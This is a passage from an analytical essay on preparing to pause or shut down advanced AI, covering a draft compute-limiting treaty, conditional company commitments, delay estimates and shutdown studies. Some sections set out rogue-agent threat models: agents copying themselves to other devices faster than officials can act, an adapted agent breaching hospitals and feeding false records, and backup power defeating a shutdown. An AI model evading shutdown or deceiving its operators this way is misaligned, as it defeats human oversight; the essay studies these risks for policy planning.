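They have several reasons for not waiting. The infrastructure could take years to build, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, whereas a frightening incident could change political opinion in a week. Waiting also makes the job harder, because companies sell more AI chips every year, to more owners in more places, and governments that come to see AI as decisive may build secret data centres. A warning may never come, or may come too late. Once somebody has trained a system that is dangerous merely to run, governments have to police how people use AI as well as how they train it, which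 would require much more intrusive controls.

The last reason is that the same tools would be useful to people who don't believe AI will cause extinction. A government that knows where the chips are and who is training what on them can better keep dangerous models from terrorists.

The claim that the capacity should be uncontroversial is the weakest part of this case. Unlike a fire extinguisher, an Off Switch would affect people long before anyone used it, because it would need registers of chips, inspectors in data centres and a legal power to close them. Barnett and Scher admit that a government could abuse the switch for authoritarian ends. They reply that an early, multilateral design carries less of this risk than a race which ends with one state in control. That is a good argument for sharing control of the switch among several states, but the switch would still burden people who think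 nobody will need it.

### Finding the chips

MIRI's team later drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every other state. The treaty would control computing power because it is the easiest ingredient of AI to count. Frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, whereas anyone can copy the other ingredients, ideas and data.

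The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another like them or use more than 10²³ further operations to improve an old one. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they limit computing instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

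The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues count chips in units of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. Under realistic but favourable conditions, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Sixteen of them would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. Scher and colleagues therefore let people keep up to sixteen such chips unmonitored and require every larger cluster to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Hardly any private individual owns as many as sixteen.

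The largest chip clusters are hard to hide from governments. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. For clusters that small, police and tax officials would have to rely on sales records, compulsory declarations, payments for surrendered chips, sting operations and tips from whistleblowers.

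The draft gives each state 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit, but the timeline in the appendix is longer. Authorities would register the largest sites on the first day and clusters of 100 chips by the hundredth, but wouldn't register clusters of 16 until the second year. The delay would do little harm if the small clusters stayed small, since each would need two years to complete a banned run, but it would be more serious if somebody gathered them together. The same researchers estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and few of those will appear in accurate sales records.

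New chips are easier to follow. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. But China is building its own supply chain, so these bottlenecks may not last.

### Watching what the chips do

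Inspectors would have to check what chips are doing as well as where they are. Companies could still run existing models, and from the outside, a chip answering customers' questions looks much like one training a forbidden successor. The draft gives inspectors several ways to tell them apart, including cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and repeating some of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. If these methods didn't provide enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off.

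Better technology might replace some of the inspectors. Engineers could build chips that report what they are doing or stop working without a valid licence. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions could be available in months. They have seen little progress since then.

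Before a medium-sized training run, a laboratory would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would each have to approve the run in writing, and the laboratory could use only techniques from an approved list. If the model then showed worrying abilities, the coalition's technical body could order a pause. The treaty would make it routine for American companies to show their training code to Chinese officials, which is difficult to imagine today.

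### Who could give the order?

Barnett and Scher leave open the important legal question of whether the US president could halt AI development tomorrow if he wanted to. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the government could already require American companies to slow down, and that this would take little time to set up. Preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

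Their simplest measure is to make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers, which leaves none for training. An auditor can check this rule without deciding which research is dangerous. A milder version would reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, and companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research so that they couldn't disguise ordinary development as safety work.

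This is consistent with the 1,386 employees' statement that the tools are missing, because they were writing about the whole frontier and a US order binds only US companies. Lifland and colleagues argue that the order would also slow Chinese companies a little, because those companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and would have less advanced work to steal. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, someone else would catch up within perhaps a couple of years.

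For a longer pause, states have to be able to check on each other. The draft treaty creates a technical body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and places it under an Executive Council whose two initial members, the United States and China, each have a veto. The treaty also relies on the two countries continuing to spy on each other, because neither government would accept the inspectors' findings alone.

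Nothing like this exists, but Scher and colleagues list smaller steps that governments could take now, such as mapping the world's data centres, funding trials of inspection methods and opening hotlines between Washington and Beijing. The White House has begun moving towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

### How the treaty could fail

Hidden chips are the obvious weakness. A government that wanted to cheat could deliberately do a poor job of searching for them, and small clusters would be the easiest to miss. Scher and colleagues answer that a secret project capable of reaching superintelligence would need so many chips, engineers and power lines that someone would notice or talk. This is plausible for 2025 methods but becomes less so as training gets more efficient.

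A pause would become harder to enforce as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen unmonitored chips could then train it in a week. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and possibly infeasible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought roughly two years' worth of improvement at once.

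So the treaty also restricts research. States would forbid work on better training methods and check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. It helps that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a ban on research is still much harder to verify than a ban on data centres, because developing an idea doesn't require a power station. Scher and colleagues dislike the restriction but think the treaty fails without it. They believed their scheme would be sufficient if governments adopted it in November 2025. A year later, if the trend has held, a given number of chips can produce what would have taken three times as many then.

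States that refuse to join are the other threat. Treaty members would deny them chips and chip-making equipment, then apply sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty would permit cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Much of this is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel got nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea got them after joining and then leaving. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it would not survive a single failure of their treaty.

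That explains why the draft treaty provides for military action. It also casts doubt on Barnett and Scher's table, which rates the risk of war as "low". The rating is reasonable if nearly every state joins willingly, but if a nuclear-armed state refused, the coalition would have to choose between attacking it and letting the treaty fail.

### Promises with a trigger

Companies and governments that won't pause now or sign a treaty can still promise to pause later if certain conditions are met. An if-then commitment of this kind needs a threshold, an action to take once it is crossed, and someone to judge whether it has been. For example, a company might promise to stop training more capable models if a model can break into well-defended computer systems unaided, and not to resume until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work.

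The threshold has to be something people can measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recently suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, and not cross them until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. Pachocki had noted that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements made after the first stage of training. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but would presumably score badly on any text containing Zs.

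Other commitments leave the threshold to judgement. Under one popular proposal, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it can't convince them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the auditors would be making unprincipled decisions under heavy pressure to approve the model.

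Amodei's November essay contains a commitment with an even softer threshold. He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". The promised action is clear, but it depends on Anthropic's own judgment, so an outsider could not show that the company had broken the promise.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if a model became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Critics cited that decision in November when they declared Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

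The drawback of a unilateral promise is that the company must stop while competitors that promised nothing carry on. Even so, one such promise helped bring about OpenAI's August pause.

### "We stop if others stop"

In another kind of commitment, a company promises to stop if its competitors do, which protects it from losing ground. But every company could make and keep this promise without any of them ever stopping, a weakness that if-then commitments don't have. Either one company has to stop first, or they all have to agree on a date. Each company then needs to know that the others really have stopped, which brings back the problem of verification.

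In September 2026 the leading companies seemed close to such an arrangement. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models. By the night it was published, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI had publicly agreed, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter post *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026). None had promised to stop anything by a particular date.

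Less than a week later, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, since customers usually pay more for less as a result. A company may slow down on its own and say so publicly. The legal danger comes from coordinating with competitors, and "we stop if you stop" sounds a lot like an offer to do that.

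Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help companies exchange safety information, but an agreed pause is more drastic, and lawyers would probably want something firmer than guidance before approving it. A law ordering every company to stop would avoid this problem, because a company that obeys the law has not made a deal with its rivals.

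Governments can make joint promises without that worry, but so far they have promised little. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the document sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The Paris Call therefore lacks the threshold that a conditional commitment needs, and it doesn't oblige anyone to pause. The alerts could still help, because states must know about an emergency before they can respond to it.

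### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic delayed a training run after dropping its promise to pause. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model (Avery Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Amodei wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted it.

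Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and planned to spend the time on their later training anyway. Outsiders can't check this, which is a small-scale version of the verification problem.

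The next day Lifland published an estimate of how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities, using the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research. If one pretraining run is delayed by six weeks and all other research and development continues, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

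The loss is so large because the delay holds up only one input to progress. During the six weeks, researchers can go on testing ideas, improving existing models and using those models to speed up their work. They can then apply what they have learned to the postponed run when it starts.

Lifland compares this with a measure that affects the research itself. Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait.

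| Measure | Assumption in the estimate | Full automation of AI research comes later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work comes later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | In force from January 2027, for every improvement in a model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

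These are medians of very wide ranges. The waits gain more time than the six-week delay because they recur with every new AI model and slow down the process by which AI improves AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that the gains are limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures comes near that. The mathematician Olle Häggström had likened Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After seeing the 14-day offer, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic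 is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 kilometres an hour.

The figure of two to three days measures only postponement. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, that could matter more than a few days' delay, but the estimate doesn't include that benefit. The figure also depends on a model of a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish. Still, it undermines the idea that a company can gain much time by postponing its largest run while its researchers carry on as before.

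The estimate also doesn't apply to a pause in research as a whole, which Lifland recommends. Lifland thinks such a pause would have to last many years to make the risk very small, and the American lead over China is far shorter than that. Lifland therefore argues that the United States should stop first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and use the time to negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

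## Does the case for preparing early hold for AI?

Advocates of AI emergency options often use parts of the arm-the-future argument, but none of the proposals described so far states it in full. The list below is a reconstruction that applies Gardiner's nine steps to AI. "Stopping AI" covers both switching off running systems and halting the development of more capable ones.

1. Developing AI safely, and slowly enough to do so, is by far the best protection against an AI catastrophe.
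2. Companies and governments have so far made little progress on this.
3. The near future will probably be no different.
4. So people may one day have to choose between a catastrophe and stopping AI abruptly.
5. Both would be bad.
6. Stopping would be less bad.
7. So people who had to choose should stop AI.
8. Unless serious preparation begins soon, they will be unable to.
9. So preparation must begin now.

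### A shorter record and a nearer emergency

The first three steps are weaker than their climate counterparts. Climate negotiators can measure their failure in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but no comparable figure exists for how recklessly companies are developing AI. The record is also short and mixed. In May 2024, twenty AI companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, but eight had not kept the promise, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). California has required large developers to publish and follow such a framework since January 2026. A couple of years of uneven progress is a poor basis for forecasting failure compared with the fifteen years of rising emissions Gardiner could cite.

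Step 4, the forced choice, is stronger for shutdown than it was for sulphur. Gardiner thought the climate emergency was probably at least fifty years away, whereas OpenAI has already had to stop its own agents during an incident. The moment of choice is harder to recognise for a pause, because a training run that will produce a dangerous model may look like any other. Conditional commitments are meant to solve this by specifying in advance when to pause.

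In some emergencies, though, a stop may not be possible. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work. Step 4 therefore holds for a middle range of emergencies, those serious enough to justify a stop but still at a stage when a stop could work.

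### Adding sulphur, withdrawing AI

Gardiner calls aerosol injection an evil in a modest sense, meaning that people have serious reason to avoid it. Much of that reason is that it adds a new and poorly understood intervention to a climate people have already disturbed. Shutting down advanced AI removes something that banks and hospitals managed without a few years ago, so the effects are easier to predict than those of a decade of spraying on the monsoon. The presumption against shutdown is therefore weaker, and step 5 needs a different defence.

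That defence depends on how a shutdown affects the people who lose by it. Switching off a ventilator is also a withdrawal, and it can kill the patient. A shutdown power can also harm people when no AI system is out of control, because whoever holds it can cut off a competitor or a foreign country.

Some proposed responses to a rogue AI do add something harmful. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools deployed against the rogue system. To produce the pulse, a government would detonate a nuclear weapon far above the ground, which would damage electronics over a huge area. The pulse is much more like sulphur injection than like suspending an account, so anyone who wants to prepare it needs the whole lesser-evil argument.

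A pause fits the argument badly for the opposite reason. Slower development is part of the remedy that step 1 prefers, so a pause is more like an abrupt cut in emissions than like sulphur. Anyone who already favours slower development can defend a pause without calling it an evil. Most of the harm comes from enforcing it, through inspectors in data centres and, in the MIRI team's draft treaty, the threat of military strikes. A conditional commitment does no harm by itself, and whether it is good or bad depends on the action it promises.

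### The cost of stopping

If an aerosol programme ended suddenly, the warming it had been hiding would return. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, call this hidden warming "ecological debt".

Ending a spraying programme does little harm early on but could be disastrous later, because more warming returns the longer the programme has run. In Hartzmark and Shue's simplified climate, each doubling of carbon dioxide adds 2.3 °C. Suppose spraying begins at 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide and holds the temperature steady from then on. If the programme collapsed at 510 parts per million, less than 0.1 °C of warming would return. The figure would be 0.6 °C at 600 parts per million and about 1.6 °C at 800.

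Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5 percent chance of sudden termination each year, or about 22 percent over fifty years. They also assume that termination permanently reduces productivity, by 12.5 percent at 800 parts per million. Even so, in their baseline the world is better off with geoengineering than without it. The result can reverse if termination is very likely and already harmful at moderate levels of carbon.

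An AI shutdown would cause a shock comparable to that of ending an aerosol programme, but the shock would come when the emergency measure begins, because people would already depend on the dangerous technology itself. As that dependence grows, a government has more reason to avoid a shutdown, whereas growing dependence on aerosols gives a government more reason to continue the programme. This comparison is an inference from the two literatures, since Hartzmark and Shue do not discuss AI.

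*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch an AI system off, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. For example, a hospital that lets an AI system draw up its staff rota could go back to the old spreadsheet in an afternoon this year. In ten years the spreadsheet may be gone, the person who understood it may have retired, and the hospital may have cut its staff to a level that only the AI system can make work.

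*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) also describes this as a debt. Employers who replace workers with AI save money immediately, while the human skill needed to maintain complex systems declines. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people lose a skill by delegating it to AI and recover it much more slowly once the AI is gone. In the model, a society that delegates for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover. This is hard to believe, because people who have never had a skill can usually learn it in a few years from a teacher or a good textbook. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, though the shortage of teachers would be a problem.

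The AI shock arrives faster than the climate one. Aerosols take a year or more to fall out of the air, so operators who lose their aircraft have some time to find others. A hospital that loses its AI system is affected immediately. But if the alarm turns out to be false, the hospital can have the system back the next day, and it can get through one night on paper records. The harm from a shutdown depends heavily on how long it lasts and on whether anything else can do the system's work.

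Both of those can be improved in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. In one setting of the model in *The enrichment paradox*, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI preserves 92 percent more capability than having no such rule. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and urges organisations to plan for one. Preparing for a shutdown is therefore partly a job for the people who use AI, and they can start without a treaty or an act of Congress.

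Pausing development is less disruptive in this respect, because the models people already use keep running. The bigger shock may come when the pause ends. Suppose governments banned large training runs for four years while researchers went on improving their methods. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues use, a factor of three each year, the first run after the ban would have 81 times the effective computing power of a run of the same size just before it. Like masked warming, the postponed progress would arrive suddenly. A pause that also covered research would make this jump smaller, which is another argument for the research restrictions that the treaty's drafters dislike.

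Conditional commitments have the same drawbacks. A company that promises to withdraw a model if it proves dangerous will find the promise harder to keep once thousands of businesses rely on that model. Step 6 is therefore most secure when society depends little on AI or has good fallbacks. In a moderate emergency, stopping could do more harm than continuing if society is very dependent on AI.

### Could a government improvise?

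In June 2026, the US government stopped two of the world's leading AI models without a law written for the purpose. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Late that evening, Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). By Saturday, Anthropic had shut off both models for all its customers (Bloomberg 2026, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*).

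The Commerce Department had used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their extension to AI models and access to them "unprecedented". Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible. Officials had improvised a stop in about a day, which is direct evidence against step 8.

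It was an easy case, however. Anthropic obeyed the order even though it thought the order rested on a misunderstanding. The company also knew where its models were running and could already switch off access. The stop was still crude, since an order aimed at foreigners cut off American customers too, and by the end of the month the government was authorising release to certain trusted partners. Customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which stayed available throughout, but they might not have that option if a government tried to stop every advanced model at once.

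Colgan and colleagues, at Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, consider a harder case, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The adapted agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false records so that nothing looks wrong. The original developer has no control over the agent or the machines it runs on.

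Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally stop such a system by cutting its electricity. They would probably have to go through the courts. They might also struggle to find the right building, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one, and many smaller sites could host it. Cutting the grid connection might not be enough either, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost grid power. In a desperate emergency officials might ignore the legal obstacles, but backup generators could still keep the system running.

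The same analysis finds that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 15 September 2026, comes somewhat closer to addressing how to carry it out. According to McEachran, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents.

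The June order and the Brown scenario are compatible. Officials can improvise a broad stop when a cooperative company controls the system. Step 8 holds when the company won't cooperate, nobody can locate the system, or the stop must spare most users, because officials need to prepare for those cases in advance.

### Which capabilities take preparation?

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tries to test step 8 across many emergencies. Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. Pandemic influenza headed the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the resulting plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues therefore collected nearly thirty AI emergencies, rather than trying to pick the most likely one, and asked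 what a government would need in each.

They divided the emergencies into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class they chose three features with two possible values each, then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether a few actors or many had the technology, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun improving itself. The method was meant to keep the threat that most worried the planners from dominating the list. In an earlier US planning exercise, twelve of the fifteen underlying scenarios had concerned terrorism.

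In the study, a "capability" is an action a government can apply to a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. For each scenario, the raters asked whether the capability would meet a need, whether the response would fail without it, how much it would help, and what harm it would do. They also asked whether it was "deployable", meaning that a competent government could assemble it in time without preparation.

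Twelve of the thirteen rated capabilities generally failed that last test. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, compared with 38 percent for biological threats and 36 percent for cyber threats. The difference makes sense because governments already have epidemiologists and cybersecurity teams but no established service for recapturing an AI system.

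Loss-of-control scenarios also required up to twelve of the thirteen capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government with only some of the set "may effectively hold nothing". If each of the twelve had a 90 percent chance of working and failures were independent, the chance that all twelve worked would be 28 percent. On this view, building a kill switch without the authority to use it and the people to detect the incident would waste money. The count of twelve may overstate the problem, though, because the raters could also treat a capability as necessary when some other necessary measure depended on it.

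The study also suggests that a government wanting options useful in almost any emergency should start with coordination. Getting the responsible institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules that the team tried, and both are relatively cheap to prepare. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators would take part. Containment, the group that includes shutdown, was the only group required in the existential scenarios but not in the global-catastrophic ones. Yet cutting off a deployed system could change the course of the crisis without severe side effects in 32 percent of all scenarios, more than any other capability rated. A government worried about the worst cases will therefore also want the ability to shut systems down.

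All of this comes from a small pilot. The team's own members rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, giving each at most two ratings. They call the assessments "arguably underpowered" and treat the particular ranking as tentative. Whether a government could improvise an action that no state has ever taken is an informed guess, and people who join an AI governance taskforce may be more likely than others to guess that it couldn't.

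Another limit affects step 9. The study identifies what a government should have ready but not when to start building it. A finding that twelve capabilities need preparation supports preparing before the crisis, but whether to start now depends on how the lead time compares with the time remaining.

Preparing the capacity to pause AI development takes years, both to register small chip clusters and to develop tamper-resistant chips. A company can write a conditional commitment in an afternoon, but someone must also be able to check whether its condition has been met, which is harder to prepare for. Mengesha and colleagues report that the latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. They add that outsiders still have no reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed a published threshold.

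### China's emergency plans

China's government began by adding AI to its existing emergency response system. According to Zhang and colleagues, the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that the country should establish "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. In September, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services.

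The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They follow the sequence that Chinese authorities use for floods and epidemics: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, then recovery and reconstruction. China has been building this general system since the early 2000s, so AI planners could use its existing chain of responsibility. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's risk register, by contrast, classes AI as a chronic risk rather than an acute one, so a separate review of national capabilities is the only current route for planning an acute response.

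Including AI in the plan does not mean that anyone can carry out a shutdown. Zhang and colleagues find that China's current measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, while its preparations for catastrophic risk remain underdeveloped. They recommend requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safety measures at set thresholds, which would turn conditional commitments into law.

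Chinese regulators acted quickly in one small case. Early in 2026, technology companies and local governments rapidly took up OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate other software. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. Limiting a tool's spread is much easier than stopping a system that has escaped, but the regulators acted before a disaster. China's experience suggests that a state can shorten its lead times by preparing for emergencies in general, without knowing what the next one will be.

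### The wall around the pond

Even if steps 1 to 8 are true, Gardiner would still ask whether something else would be a better use of the same effort. He uses the example of a wall around the pond to argue that if a good option can prevent the emergency, the fact that people would choose a lesser evil once it came may be irrelevant to today's decision.

Zhang and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI. They compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes and damage control to fire escapes, and they say they are more interested in prevention. That's a fair preference, although real building codes usually require exits too. The AI equivalents of the wall include training methods that make models safer, better security for model weights, and tests before a model gets access to anything important.

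As before, let *p* be the chance of the emergency and *L* the loss it would cause. Suppose that a given budget could reduce *p* by a fraction *a* if spent on prevention, or reduce *L* by a fraction *b* if spent on a backup. Prevention leaves an expected loss of (1 − *a*)*pL*, and the backup leaves (1 − *b*)*pL*, so prevention is the better use of the budget whenever *a* is larger than *b*, however likely the emergency is. A government that can afford both reduces the expected loss to (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*pL*. If *a* and *b* are both one half, a quarter of the original expected loss remains. These calculations assume that the backup does not itself change *p*.

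Nobody knows the values of *a* or *b* for AI. A good switch might prevent nearly all the damage from an agent confined to one company's servers, but almost none from an agent that has copied itself around the world. Prevention is just as uncertain, because researchers cannot yet show that a dangerously capable model is safe. With so much uncertainty about which measure will work, putting everything into one is a gamble. The first money spent on each also tends to do the most good, which is another reason to fund both.

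Emergency preparation and prevention often need different people. A lawyer who works out how a court could order a data centre to shut down would probably not have invented a better training method instead. Some equipment also serves both purposes. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, can reveal a flaw before a model's release and trigger a stop during an incident. Gardiner's objection is stronger against expensive, specialised options such as the electromagnetic pulse, and against anything that takes up the limited time heads of government have for AI. It is weaker against emergency contacts and fallback procedures.

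It is also much weaker against a pause, because pausing before a dangerous model exists is itself prevention. The chip registers and inspectors would eventually enforce slower development, even though they might look like an emergency option until they are used.

Gardiner's other suggestion, a strategic reserve of solar panels, would help people cope with a climate emergency without resorting to sulphur. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a reserve of ways to work without it, such as older software that still runs, staff who practise doing the job by hand, and paper forms. This reserve would be useful in an ordinary outage as well as a catastrophe. It would also make shutting down AI less harmful, so although it is an alternative to a kill switch, it is also one of the best things to build alongside one.

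### Should AI preparation wait, as geoengineering research perhaps should?

An opponent of early geoengineering research has faced this question in an online discussion. The opponent had argued that research should wait several decades, because the major powers would first have to agree on how to alter the world's weather and would probably not do so until warming approached 4 °C, at least fifty years away. On this view, scientists could start around mid-century and still have twenty years to prepare, while earlier research might weaken support for emission cuts or uncover a dangerous way to manipulate the weather.

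A commenter objected that this reasoning would also rule out AI safety research, since human-level AI seemed a good way off too, and safety research might lead people to underestimate the danger or speed up development. The opponent of early research replied that the cases differed. Some people saw a real chance of human-level AI within twenty years, and the philosopher Toby Ord's median estimate fell within that period. The downsides of AI safety research also seemed minimal to the opponent, who had never seen anyone give them as a reason not to do it, whereas worries about the downsides of geoengineering had made it close to taboo among climate researchers.

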